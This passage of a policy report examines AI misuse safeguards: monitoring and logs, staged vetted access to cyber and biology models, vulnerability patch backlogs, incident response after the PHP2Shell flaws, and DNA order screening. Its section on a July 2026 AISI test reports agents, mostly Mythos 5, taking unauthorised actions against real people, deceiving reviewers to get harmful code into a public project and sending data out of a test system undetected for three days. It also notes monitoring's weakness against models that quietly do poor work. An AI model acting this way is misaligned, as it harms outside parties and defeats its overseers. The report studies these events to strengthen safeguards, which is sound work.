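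These arrangements suggest that developers can keep much of the benefit of logging without collecting everyone's data in one place, where it would be a tempting target for thieves. But Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer's security team now has to staff the alert queue. A busy team may ignore alerts, and a dishonest employee on the team could do so deliberately. An attacker using stolen accounts at several companies might also be harder to catch if each company reviews only its own alerts. Until the new system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with no retention, so Anthropic has accepted a temporary gap.

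A general monitoring system could be used to suppress any topic, and encryption keys don't prevent that. The software that hands over questions about pathogens could do the same for questions about a protest or a rival product. The restriction on AI development already comes close to this kind of use. Anthropic presents it as a safety measure, but it also protects the company from competitors, and Mowshowitz suspects a mixture of motives. Publishing the rules and telling users whenever a filter takes effect are partial remedies, since they let outsiders see what a company is blocking but can't make it stop.

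### Models nobody can monitor

Monitoring cannot cover open-weight models. Like weight security, it therefore only delays misuse of the newest abilities until an open-weight model has them too, though the delay is still worth having.

The distillation classifier may lengthen the delay a little. Anthropic says it has found large-scale attempts to train competing models on Claude's answers, and worries that the resulting models could spread without safeguards. Blocking such attempts helps against every hazard the copied model would have posed, so this classifier is more general than the other filters. Its effect is hard to measure because rivals can also improve their models in other ways.

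Monitoring is less effective against a hosted model that misbehaves on its own. The logs can help, and Anthropic's new arrangement for businesses is meant to detect misbehaving agents as well as malicious users. But Anthropic considers its monitoring of models at other organisations only a weak protection against misaligned behaviour, because it sees much less there than it does internally. A classifier trained to spot human criminals may also miss a model that quietly does poor work.

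### How much a shared platform saves

In the worked example, a developer spent 2 in advance so that it could finish a specific safeguard for 6 after a warning. A monitoring platform is the same kind of investment. When Anthropic found that its models had become exceptionally good at hacking, it already had the two-stage design and experience running classifiers for weapons. It had strong cyber safeguards ready for general release less than three months later.

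Anthropic needed more than the existing platform to move that quickly. In the month before the launch, it moved staff from other teams to double the number of researchers and engineers working on the problem. It also used very wide safety margins, which shifted part of the burden to users. The platform seems to have saved Anthropic from rebuilding the infrastructure, but much of the skilled work still had to be done.

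On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay on slowing AI development. The company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes the aim as making sure that safety and security measures keep up with development. Separately, Anthropic delayed its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Amodei may extend that delay if progress on safety and security is too slow by January.

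The release pause suggests that a shared platform does not necessarily make the next filter easy to build. Anthropic already had logs, routing, reviewers and nearly two years of work on this type of classifier, but still did not think its filters were good enough for its next models. Most of the work of improving filters is specific to each hazard, and a developer cannot do it in advance by adding storage or software.

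Some of that work also has to be repeated for every model, even if the hazards stay the same. In the system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic explains that it chose a wider safety margin because the model was better at hacking. The model's classifiers produced fewer false alarms than Fable 5's had at launch, but were still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's. A request that slips through can do more damage with a more capable model, so a filter that was good enough for one model may not be good enough for its successor.

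The pause is only limited evidence of how much the platform saved. Anthropic might have needed a longer pause without the platform, and the company also had a reason to set an example, because Amodei was arguing for laws to slow the whole industry. The evidence fits a modest estimate of the savings better than either extreme.

A developer should probably build logging and review first, and the classifier software is worth having early if any misuse hazard is likely. Preparing rules, examples and expert tests for each hazard is more expensive, so the developer has to decide how many sets to prepare before a warning comes. Work on a hazard that never appears is largely wasted, but if a hazard does appear, a developer that has prepared nothing will have to choose between delaying a model and blocking a whole field of science.

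## Giving vetted users access first

Staged access lets a developer avoid that choice. Legitimate specialists can keep working while everyone else waits or uses a filtered version. If the vetted users include defenders, those defenders have time to prepare before attackers get a similar tool.

### Applying, using and losing access

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber, its programme for security work, in February 2026 with automated identity checks. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*, the company later added tiers for people willing to give more proof that they are defenders. Individuals verify their own identity, and companies apply for a whole team. On the form for companies, applicants identify the organisation and a contact person, describe their relationship with OpenAI and explain what they want access for. Their answers and formal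 assurances become part of the contract.

An identity check alone can't distinguish a security tester from a criminal with a valid passport. The stated purpose is important because it gives the developer something to compare with what the customer later does.

Approved users get some extra functions, not an unfiltered model. Cycode, a security company in Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, says that members can do dual-use work such as exploiting vulnerabilities, but that the blocks on ransomware and mass data theft stay on for everyone. Permission in one field doesn't extend to another. In June 2026, Anthropic announced plans to lift the biology and chemistry filters for biologists but leave the cyber filters on.

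Vetted users are still monitored, with the same 30-day logs by default. But according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, members of the cyber programme who already have an agreement that none of their data will be stored can keep it for now. Some customers may therefore have both the loosest filters and the fewest records, when looser filters would seem to call for more records.

A developer can revoke a user's access by closing the account. When the American government forced a withdrawal in June 2026, Anthropic had to cut off even the defenders using Mythos 5. It later restored that model to a set of American organisations. Revocation can't undo what a user has already learned, however, and someone who has already obtained a working exploit or a list of unpatched flaws keeps it.

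### From one restricted model to two versions

Anthropic's staff began using Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026. In tests, the model found and exploited unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. On 7 April, Anthropic announced that it would not release the model generally. Instead, it gave about 50 organisations access through Project Glasswing, for cybersecurity only. Launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation.

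Anthropic wrote in the model's system card that its main safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, did not require it to hold the model back. The most prominent case of staged access so far therefore resulted from a judgement Anthropic made at the time, not from an if-then commitment.

The restriction was crude because Mythos Preview was a general-purpose model, as Willison (2026) pointed out on launch day. Limiting access because of its hacking skill also kept it from people who wanted help with a spreadsheet. In June, Anthropic reduced this problem by splitting its next model into the filtered Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5 for Glasswing partners.

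| Date in 2026 | Who gained access | What they could use |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | About 50 organisations | Mythos Preview, for cybersecurity only |
| 2 June | About 150 more, in over 15 countries | Mythos Preview |
| 9 June | The public | Fable 5, with filters |
| 9 June | Glasswing partners | Mythos 5, without the cyber filters |
| 21 August | Business customers | Code scans and suggested patches from Mythos 5 |
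| September | The public | Fable 5.1, including searches for software flaws |
| September | A first group of life scientists | Mythos 5.1, for professional research |
| November | Security teams and life scientists who pass vetting | Mythos 5.2 |

In August Anthropic added a way for customers to benefit from a model's abilities without direct access to the model. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes security products that run Mythos in the background and return only a specific result, such as a patch. The customer cannot ask for an attack instead. The approach has limits, because an attacker could also use a list of flaws in someone else's code. Anthropic's own scanner is meant only for code the customer owns.

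In September Anthropic let anyone use Fable 5.1 to look for vulnerabilities, a function previously limited to the restricted version. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, writing exploits and testing networks by breaking into them stayed restricted. Glasswing partners therefore had about five months' head start over the public in finding flaws with a model of this class. Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* reports that in October the company merged Glasswing and the Cyber Verification Program into a single system with three tiers.

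OpenAI reached a similar arrangement by starting with automated checks open to individuals and then adding stricter tiers, whereas Anthropic started with partners it had picked and opened applications later. In May, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.5-Cyber for a limited number of people defending critical infrastructure. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that OpenAI paired it with stronger identity checks and closer monitoring, and recommended ordinary GPT-5.5 with trusted access for most security projects.

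OpenAI's June update to its cyber model reproduced 85.6% of the known vulnerabilities in the CyberGym test, compared with 81.8% for GPT-5.5, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026). On that test the specialised model is only slightly more skilled, so vetted users may mostly be gaining permission. OpenAI also started a partner programme that lets vetted security companies use its models to protect their own customers, much like Anthropic's August products.

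### Flaws found and flaws fixed

A head start protects people only if the early users make use of it. Cybersecurity is the one field where outsiders can partly measure this, because Anthropic (2026) keeps a public ledger, which anyone can reuse, of the flaws its models find in open-source software. The company first publishes only a hash, or digital fingerprint, of each flaw. Attackers can't work out the flaw from its hash, but once Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can check that they match the hash.

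| Stage, as of 2 November 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Claude models found a possible flaw | 37,966 |
| Outside security firms checked it | 6,376 |
| The firms confirmed it was real | 6,009 |
| Anthropic or the firms reported it to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| The maintainers acknowledged the report | 3,635 |
| The maintainers released a patch | 629 |

Anthropic reported 3,225 of the flaws without an outside check, so some may be false alarms. Outside firms had checked only 1,862 of the reported flaws, although they had confirmed more than three times that many. Some of the confirmed but unreported flaws are duplicates, but Anthropic acknowledges that it has not reported many real bugs because it lacks the capacity. Part of the delay therefore occurs before maintainers are told about a flaw.

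Even the number of patches is disputed. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), a review by VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, counts only 217 entries marked as fixed. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, cites VulnCheck's count of 4,866 flaws reported but not marked fixed. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, had already found a similar mismatch, with 202 fixes in the ledger when Anthropic's headline figure was 421, and suspected that nobody was checking the data carefully. Timing may explain some of the gap, since Anthropic usually waits about 45 days after a patch before it reveals a flaw. Maintainers have fixed 4% or 12% of the flaws reported to them, depending on the count.

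The backlog is also growing. A copy of the headline figures for 22 May, posted on the security mailing list Openwall (2026), shows 1,596 flaws reported and 97 patched. By November maintainers had patched another 532, but the number of unpatched flaws had risen from 1,499 to 4,458, even though Anthropic had removed many duplicates. At that rate of patching, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the backlog, even if no new reports came in.

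Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update on the project's first weeks, reports that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. That is not especially slow, but the number of reports is a problem. Many go to volunteers, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

Organisations with paid staff have been much better at fixing their own code. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. Anthropic's business customers patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks with Opus 4.7, a model anyone could use. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports a larger clean-up at Anthropic, although an internal "security issue" may be much less serious than a flaw in widely used software.

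Open-source projects might therefore benefit more from having more people to fix flaws than from a longer head start. In August Anthropic set up a $35 million fund for this purpose, but it pays in Claude credits. These can help volunteers write patches faster, but they don't pay volunteers for the time they spend reviewing patches.

Some reports may also be able to wait. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Garrity found that Claude rated 91.5% as serious and the maintainers only 51.3%. The maintainers of curl, a common tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 catalogued vulnerabilities it credits to Anthropic. The flaws may have been unimportant, or maintainers may have fixed them in time.

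Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that the ledger also omits the fixes that partners such as Microsoft or Cisco quietly make to their own products. Those fixes may be the largest benefit. Anthropic's partners reported finding more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first weeks, but there is no public count of how many they fixed.

The ledger also doesn't show how many of these flaws a public model would have found anyway. Two Firefox versions earlier, Mozilla had found less than a tenth as many flaws with Opus 4.6. The comparison is rough because the two versions contain different code, but it suggests that early access to the stronger model helped Mozilla find many more flaws.

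A patch protects only those who install it, and publishing one can show attackers where the flaw was. Axios reports that Mythos wrote an exploit for an already public Windows flaw in 31 minutes. Starting in January 2027, Anthropic plans to give maintainers 30 days to deal with serious flaws instead of the customary 90. The shorter deadline may get well-staffed companies to act faster, but overloaded volunteers might not have a fix ready before the flaws in their software become public.

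### What another hazard would need

Developers could use much of the same vetting system for any kind of misuse. Anthropic has reused its identity checks, contracts, access tiers and power to close accounts for biology. This second programme still took time. In June Anthropic expected some biologists to join within weeks, but in September it had only just enrolled the first participants. The suspension of its models in between may explain part of the delay.

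Deciding who qualifies takes separate work for each hazard. Anthropic explains in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it chose organisations whose code could cause a catastrophe if attacked, in most cases one affecting more than 100 million people. That test doesn't help in choosing biologists. A vaccine laboratory should get access based on what it can discover and how safely it handles pathogens, and judging that requires laboratory expertise.

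The value of the head start varies even more. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, and open-weight models may catch up in hacking sooner. Half a year is long enough to write and install many software patches, if there are people to do it.

The head start from early access is not long enough to build most biological defences. The first Covid-19 vaccines were authorised about 11 months after the virus's genetic sequence was published, which was exceptionally fast, and most of the world waited longer for doses. Their developers also knew which virus they were fighting. Researchers with early access to a model would have to guess which pathogen an attacker might choose, or work on defences that help against many, such as better air filtration.

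In biology, staged access is useful mainly because it reduces how much the public filter obstructs legitimate work. The public model passes requests on several subjects to a weaker model, including molecular design, which Mythos 5.1 is very good at. Anthropic had Mythos 5.1 design proteins that attach to targets in the body, an early step towards many drugs. Nearly half of its designs worked in outside laboratories, compared with a typical 10 to 15%. A filter without an access programme would keep that ability from every drug developer. Since the benefit doesn't depend on an attack, it counts as a co-benefit, and the programme could be close to no-regret in the strict sense for an AI developer that already has the filter.

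When the dangerous capability is automated AI research, the first user is the developer itself. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview six weeks before the Glasswing partners did. A company can use that time to strengthen its safeguards, but it can also use it to build the next model faster. That is the danger here, and vetting customers does not prevent it.

When the danger is loss of control, the developer has to vet the model rather than its users. The developer can stage access by limiting which staff use a new model and what the model can access, then relaxing the limits as evidence comes in. Before letting most of its staff use Mythos Preview, Anthropic spent 24 hours testing whether the model might damage the company's own systems, its first such review. The model passed, but Anthropic still found problems in its safety processes after staff had started using the model. One day is a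 very short first stage for a hazard that may appear only in long or unusual tasks.

### Who decides who counts as a defender

The main political objection to staged access is that it gives AI companies power over other people's security. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. A security firm without access may be unable to match a competitor that has it. Selective access also lets AI companies charge for abilities they consider too dangerous to sell openly.

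Anthropic's choice of partners is defensible for widely used software. When Microsoft or the Linux Foundation fixes a flaw, everyone who runs the software can benefit, so a few well-chosen organisations can protect a large number of people. That reasoning doesn't apply to software that only one hospital or water company uses. Anthropic estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced cyber tools. In June about 200 organisations had them, or at most one in a thousand of that number.

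Access can also depend on nationality. Glasswing had partners in more than 15 countries, but Mythos 5.1 went only to American organisations at first, while Anthropic discussed wider access with the government. A foreign power company excluded from such a release can still install the patches that American vendors release, but it can't use the model to examine its own systems.

Scientists also complain about restricted access. According to IntuitionLabs (2026), the biology programme was open by invitation only in September. Everyone else could have some questions sent to an older model, which makes experiments harder to repeat. IntuitionLabs advises researchers to record every switch and rerun important analyses. By November life scientists could apply for access, which is fairer, but a formal application still favours people at established institutions over students and independent researchers.

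Opening the programmes to everyone with a plausible reason would answer most of these complaints, but each new member gives attackers another way in. If 200 organisations each had a 1% chance per year of losing control of an account, the chance that at least one did in a given year would be 87%. Outsiders reportedly got into Mythos Preview in the month it launched. Wider access is therefore safer when most newcomers receive only finished patches, as in Anthropic's August products, and when the developer monitors the accounts that can do more.

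The AI company could let an outside body hear appeals from people it turns down, so that it isn't the only judge. It could also publish its criteria and promise a decision by a set date. It would have to write most of these rules only once, because a biologist and a security tester need much the same protection from an arbitrary refusal.

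## Incident response teams and the staff behind them

Early access gives defenders time to repair software, but attackers exploit some flaws first, and some harm begins without any attacker. An incident response team takes charge in both cases. Of the four general safeguards, it depends least on the developer keeping control of the model. A team can't switch off a stolen or open-weight model, but it can still limit the damage the model is used to cause.

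### The response cycle

The work falls into six steps, and the last feeds back into the first.

| Step | People | Contacts | Legal powers | Technical means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Planners, trainers | A named person at each developer, cloud company and agency | Agreement on who may order what | Written plans, drills |
| Detect | Staff on duty at all hours | Researchers, customers and members of the public who may notice first | Right to receive reports | Monitoring, an emergency phone line |
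| Assess | Specialists in the hazard and in the model | The developer's engineers | Access to logs and to the model | Isolated computers for testing |
| Contain | Someone senior enough to decide | Whoever controls the affected systems | Owner's consent, or power to order a shutdown | Off switches, network blocks |
| Recover | Engineers or doctors | Victims, owners of damaged systems | Emergency funds, permission to work on other people's systems | Patches, clean backups, medicines |
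| Learn | Investigators who did not run the response | Other developers and agencies | Power to demand records and require changes | Preserved logs, a way to replay the incident |

A company can switch off its own model without asking anyone. Legal powers matter when the affected system belongs to someone else, so a government team needs more of them than a company's team does.

### The PHP emergency of October 2026

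The programming language PHP runs about 70% of websites. On 21 October 2026 its maintainers released emergency fixes for two flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, that let an attacker take over a server. Krebs (2026), in *Widespread PHP Flaw May Cause Many Site Outages Today*, quotes researchers at the security company Wiz as saying that the flaws were decades old but that exploiting them was at the edge of what humans could manage, and AI models made it much easier.

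Preparation had been poor. The PHP Foundation, which supports the language, had known about one of the flaws since 2024, but the people responsible could not agree on a fix. *A structural failure* (Constantin, 2026) takes its title from the foundation's own description of the delay. The bugs also looked impossible to exploit at the time, according to *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026). In May, five months before the emergency, the PHP Foundation (2026) announced a grant for a security team. But *The PHP Foundation Launches an Ecosystem Security Team* (Laravel News) reports that the team leader's post was for only six months, so a contract that began in May would have run out within weeks of the emergency.

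Detection went about as well as it could have. Earlier in 2026, the security firm Calif built a working attack with the help of AI and reported it to the foundation. Calif, Wiz, OpenAI and the PHP team then had months to measure the problem, check the patches and quietly get them to the largest web hosts.

Secrecy around the flaws weakened in the days before the release. Amazon recorded an attempted attack on 17 October, four days before the release, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). PHP brought the release forward when the flaws' catalogue numbers began to circulate online. The patch came out at 13:40 UTC, according to EconoTimes' *PHP's Emergency Fixes Highlight Reliance on Limited Security Staff* (2026). Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, had started blocking attacks at 3:02 that morning, so its customers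 had some protection more than ten hours before the public patch.

Others contained the problem more crudely, by taking systems offline. *Governments across Europe take sites offline over PHP security flaws* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes officials taking down their own websites, and the Wikimedia Foundation took supporting services offline until it could patch them safely. These shutdowns required no emergency powers because each owner could decide for itself.

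Recovery was much slower. InfoQ describes operators spending the day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the fix and how to tell whether it had installed. The official fixes covered versions 8.2 to 8.5, but the flaws went back to version 5.4, so anyone running an older version had to upgrade or find a fix elsewhere. A patch also doesn't remove an intruder who is already inside, so *After Black October* (Lojo, 2026) advises teams to look for earlier attacks and check their settings before closing the case. A week after the release, *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reported that attackers had compromised 24 firewalls in four countries. In November a related flaw reopened the same line of attack (Arghire, 2026, *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path*), and operators had to start again.

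The feared wave of mass break-ins had not come by late October. Whittaker gives the coordinated release much of the credit, but also thinks the world was lucky that the bugs were hard to exploit. In *PHP2Shell postmortem*, Irei (2026) asks whether the industry overreacted. Nobody can settle that without knowing what attackers would have done to unprotected servers, but for most government websites, a few hours offline is far less harmful than losing control of the server.

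### The July test at AISI

The second event began in July 2026 at AISI, a government laboratory, which was testing seven models on simulated networks in 122 runs. It had left internet access on and switched off the developers' cyber filters to see the models' full capabilities. In ten of the runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. In the worst case, it tried to get harmful code into a public software project and deceived people to win approval. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

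On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. Within an hour, staff had stopped every run and isolated the machines. They also disabled internal access to the most capable models. But the behaviour had started on 25 July and gone undetected for about three days. Halving the detection time would have shortened the incident by more than a day, while halving the response time would have shortened it by at most 30 minutes.

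The alert came from general security monitoring, which supports the case for general safeguards, although AISI acknowledges that monitoring designed for the test could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner. AISI had also judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and was slow to reconsider as models improved. A faster response team would not have corrected that failure of preparation.

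Containment was easy because AISI owned the machines. For recovery, AISI needed help from GitHub, which hosted the software project, to remove what the agent had left behind and notify the users it had dealt with. The law firm Lowenstein warns that other organisations may have no comparable process for notifying third parties. It advises companies to check whether their logs would let them reconstruct an agent's instructions, tools, credentials and outside contacts.

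AISI now requires staff to justify internet access for each test, is adding live monitoring, and plans an outside review by METR. In October it published a follow-up on why the model acted as it did. AISI had already named one cause in its first report: a faulty task description led the agent, in some runs, to believe it could not solve the challenge as intended. But the agent also misbehaved in some runs where it had the instructions it needed, so a response team that only improved the task descriptions would have fixed just part of the problem.

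### A hypothetical biological incident

Suppose three hospitals in one city treat patients with the same unusual infection, and genetic sequencing suggests that someone altered the pathogen. Police identify a suspect who had used a hosted AI model.

| Step | PHP flaws | AISI test | Hypothetical outbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who detects it | Security researchers | Network monitoring | Doctors and hospital laboratories |
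| Who assesses it | Security engineers | Engineers, people who can read agents' records | Epidemiologists, microbiologists, the developer's staff |
| How to contain it | Block traffic, take sites offline | Stop the runs | Isolate patients, trace contacts, close the suspect's accounts |
| Power required | Owner's consent | None beyond AISI's own | Public-health and police powers |
| How to recover | Patch, search for intruders | Clean up with GitHub | Treatment, vaccines, decontamination |

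Much of a response team's organisation would be the same whichever dangerous capability appeared. Someone has to answer the phone at night, take charge, keep a record of decisions, contact the developer and decide when to tell the public. A government could rehearse all of that with a software emergency and use the same arrangements in an outbreak.

The AI specialists would have a much smaller part, however. Closing the suspect's account might stop a second attack, but it would do nothing for people already infected. If the developer keeps logs for 30 days and the suspect last used the model two months before the first patient fell ill, the account's history will also be gone unless someone had already flagged it.

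Containment would also take far longer. Singapore, which contained its 2003 SARS outbreak completely, began quarantining people within a month of its first case and needed 11 weeks to finish, whereas AISI needed an hour. A plan written for software would go wrong if it assumed that the crisis ends once someone shuts the system down.

### A duty to notify within 24 hours

The most detailed proposal for linking developers to a government team is Ortega's *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025). Before releasing a leading model, a developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model does not pose an unacceptable risk in areas such as cyberattack, biology and loss of control. Any event that weakens a claim in the case would count as an incident, even if nobody was hurt. The developer would have to notify a government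 agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident, and the agency would coordinate containment where necessary.

Afterwards, the agency could demand documents and access to the model, find the cause and require every relevant developer to fix the same weakness. Ortega bases these powers on regulation in older industries. American laboratories must report an escaped organism to the National Institutes of Health within 24 hours, and nuclear plants must report incidents within one to 24 hours, depending on severity. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the nuclear regulator stationed at least two inspectors at every plant.

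The same procedure can serve every hazard, with one phone line and one form. Deciding whether an event weakens a claim depends on the hazard, however, and Ortega accepts that a developer may need to consult experts in the relevant field first.

The proposed rule would not have shortened the three days in which nobody noticed the AISI incident, because the 24 hours start when someone discovers it. The proposal also covers models in public use, whereas this behaviour appeared in a test, with settings no customer could buy. Developers would also have a reason to claim as little as possible, because a document with fewer claims produces fewer reportable incidents. Ortega would address this by letting the agency review each case before release. The proposal leaves open how any of this would apply to open-weight models.

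### Agreeing who acts before the crisis

Notifying an agency does little good if the agency cannot act. In December 2025, 36 experts from 12 countries discussed this problem at a closed meeting in London. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* summarises what they said, without claiming that they all agreed. They thought many organisations' response plans existed only on paper. Staff had never practised them or had forgotten their training, and nobody had tested the phone numbers under realistic conditions. The recommendations include regular drills, as well as emergency powers with explicit thresholds for use and a named person in charge.

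Mengesha proposes a public registry of response plans. A government body would publish scenarios, and developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and agencies would each file their planned response, its triggers and the resources set aside for it. The registry's staff would then look for gaps and conflicts, such as a developer planning to cut off a model within an hour when a hospital that relies on it needs a day to switch to its backup. Companies that failed to respond when their own triggers were met could lose a bond.

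This would make the coordination that ranked so highly in the AI pilot somewhat more concrete. It would also be hard to maintain. Mengesha expects companies to resist written triggers that limit their freedom, and warns that monitoring without steady funding shrinks to occasional check-ins. A registry of outdated plans might be worse than none if officials relied on it.

### What the government institutes can do

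AISI can test leading models before release, sometimes with the developer's filters off. The July incident shows that it can also investigate what an agent did and bring in the affected companies. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has tested the safeguards on Fable 5. But governments set up both bodies to give technical support, and neither is a regulator with enforcement powers.

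The Future Society describes the result as a mismatch, in which the people with the most expertise have no power to compel companies and the regulators who have that power lack the expertise. Giving the institutes enforcement powers might make developers less open with them, since developers let them test unreleased models voluntarily. It seems better to leave the power with a regulator and agree in advance that the institute's staff will advise it in an emergency. The forced withdrawal of Fable 5 in June shows that a state can find the authority to act when it wants to, but an established procedure for getting technical advice might have led to a narrower order.

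### Finding enough people

Keeping one desk on an incident response team staffed at all hours takes about five people, because a week has 168 hours and each person works 40 of them and takes holidays. A team that always had a security engineer, a biologist and an expert on AI models at their desks would need about 15 people. Letting the specialists stay at home on call would reduce that number, but they would take longer to start responding.

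The PHP Foundation, the organisation at the centre of the PHP emergency, had nothing like that. It has one full-time employee, according to Reuters' *PHP foundation 'under-funded' with one full-time staff member, director says* (2026). Radar Digital's *PHP Foundation has only one full-time employee* (2026) adds that it has 14 contractors, most of them part-time, and that the number of proposed code changes nearly doubled in a year. A volunteer, Ondřej Surý, prepared installable packages of the emergency fix. Much of the expertise came from companies that happened to be involved already.

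A reserve of outside experts would make this kind of help more dependable. Its members would keep their ordinary jobs, but the government would vet them, train them and sign contracts with them before an emergency. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) describes a limited version for software. OpenAI works with the security company Trail of Bits to have engineers review flaws found by AI and help open-source maintainers patch them. This meets the needs of overworked volunteers better than free use of a model.

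A reserve is especially useful for hazard-specific knowledge. A government may need 20 virologists for one month in ten years, and could hardly employ them all in the meantime. But experts on the most advanced models mostly work for the companies that build them, so the best-qualified person may have an interest in playing down the incident. Employers would also want their experts back if the same emergency hit everyone at once. The permanent staff therefore need enough technical people to question the advice they get.

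### What a team is worth in quiet years

The PHP emergency would have needed much the same response if humans had found the exploit without AI's help. Ordinary flaws, outages and criminal attacks are frequent, so a response team has more chances to be useful than most safeguards. Regularly handling real incidents also keeps the team in practice more fully than drills can.

Suppose a team of 15 costs $3 million a year, an ordinary emergency costs the country $20 million, and the team reduces that cost by 5%. The team would then save $1 million per emergency and cover its own cost with three emergencies a year, which would make it no-regret in the strict sense.

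However, most rich countries already have people who do this work. *European cybersecurity agency warns of PHP vulnerabilities* (van der Ceelen, 2026) reports that CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, warned of the PHP flaws on the morning of 21 October. If an existing service would have achieved four-fifths of the saving, the new team saves only an extra $200,000 per emergency and needs 15 emergencies a year to break even. Adding three AI specialists to the existing service for $600,000 would break even at three emergencies a year, if they brought the same extra saving.

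A country with a working emergency service should probably extend it instead of building a separate AI team. Its duty desk, contacts and drills are close to no-regret, and the country already pays much of their cost. Specialists in AI models are harder to justify by ordinary outages alone, but they could help in several kinds of AI emergency, so they are plausibly a robust investment.

### Where response fails

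Response comes too late for some harms. A team cannot recall published weights or a pathogen that is already spreading. The Future Society suggests that detecting and then responding may be the wrong approach to the most serious incidents, however quickly someone notices them. In the AISI incident, much depended on a few alert people, and AISI acknowledges that the margin between failure and success was sometimes narrow.

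Automatic cut-offs can help when harm spreads faster than people can respond. Stock exchanges halt trading when prices swing too far, and The Future Society recommends similar "circuit breakers" for AI systems. A developer could have software suspend an agent as soon as it contacts a system outside its task. The developer would need to set the threshold carefully, since users will be tempted to disable a cut-off that often stops legitimate work. A cut-off in a hospital or power station could also cause an emergency itself.

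An incident response team needs authority as well as time. On 11 September 2001, the American aviation regulator closed the country's airspace within an hour of the first plane hitting the World Trade Center. At Three Mile Island, the governor of Pennsylvania did not announce a partial evacuation until about 56 hours after the accident began. The cases differ in many ways, including how clear the danger was, but the aviation regulator could give its order without first negotiating with every airline. An AI response team that has to persuade a developer, a cloud company and a foreign government in turn could spend hours doing so before anyone acts.

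## Safeguards built for a single hazard

It is much better to stop a biological attack before it starts, because a response can come too late, especially in an outbreak. Some preventive safeguards each cover only one hazard, as the biology and cyber filters on Fable 5 do. Hazard-specific safeguards can also act during a model's training or testing, or after a user has taken its advice to a supplier.

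### Screening DNA orders

Someone who wants to build a virus from its genetic sequence will often need to buy DNA. Biologists order it online from companies that make any sequence the customer specifies, or print it on a benchtop machine in their own laboratory. A company that screens orders checks who the customer is and uses software to compare the sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and toxins. A specialist then examines whatever the software flags.

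Screening software is cheap. *Competitive Compliance* (Hovde, Weathers and Franz, 2026), which argues for compulsory screening, names several free tools and says that the skilled staff who review flagged orders can cost more. One commercial tool on a list kept by the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security is advertised as having a false-positive rate below 2%. At that rate, a company with 100,000 orders a year could face up to 2,000 false alarms. If each took half an hour to review, they would take 1,000 hours, or a little over half of one employee's year. Nearly all the suppliers and scientists interviewed for the paper said the biggest cost was uncertainty about how much screening is enough.

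A company that skips screening avoids these costs and can undercut competitors that screen, as the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) points out. Hovde and colleagues cite an expert estimate that 20% of orders go unscreened.

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy to narrow this gap. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that laboratories with federal life-science funding must buy DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers. Suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code), verify customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The benchtop machines must refuse any job that approved screening software has not cleared. Anyone who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and one researcher's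 violation can count against a whole institution.

The policy doesn't cover privately funded laboratories. It also has little control over foreign suppliers, although Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, thinks many may adopt screening to keep their American customers. Biologists see technical gaps too, according to the Chinese news report *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026). Kevin Esvelt of MIT warns that an attacker could order many pieces shorter than 50 letters from different suppliers and join them. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins notes that people can alter a pathogen without ordering synthetic DNA, and that the policy leaves out benchtop machines already in use.

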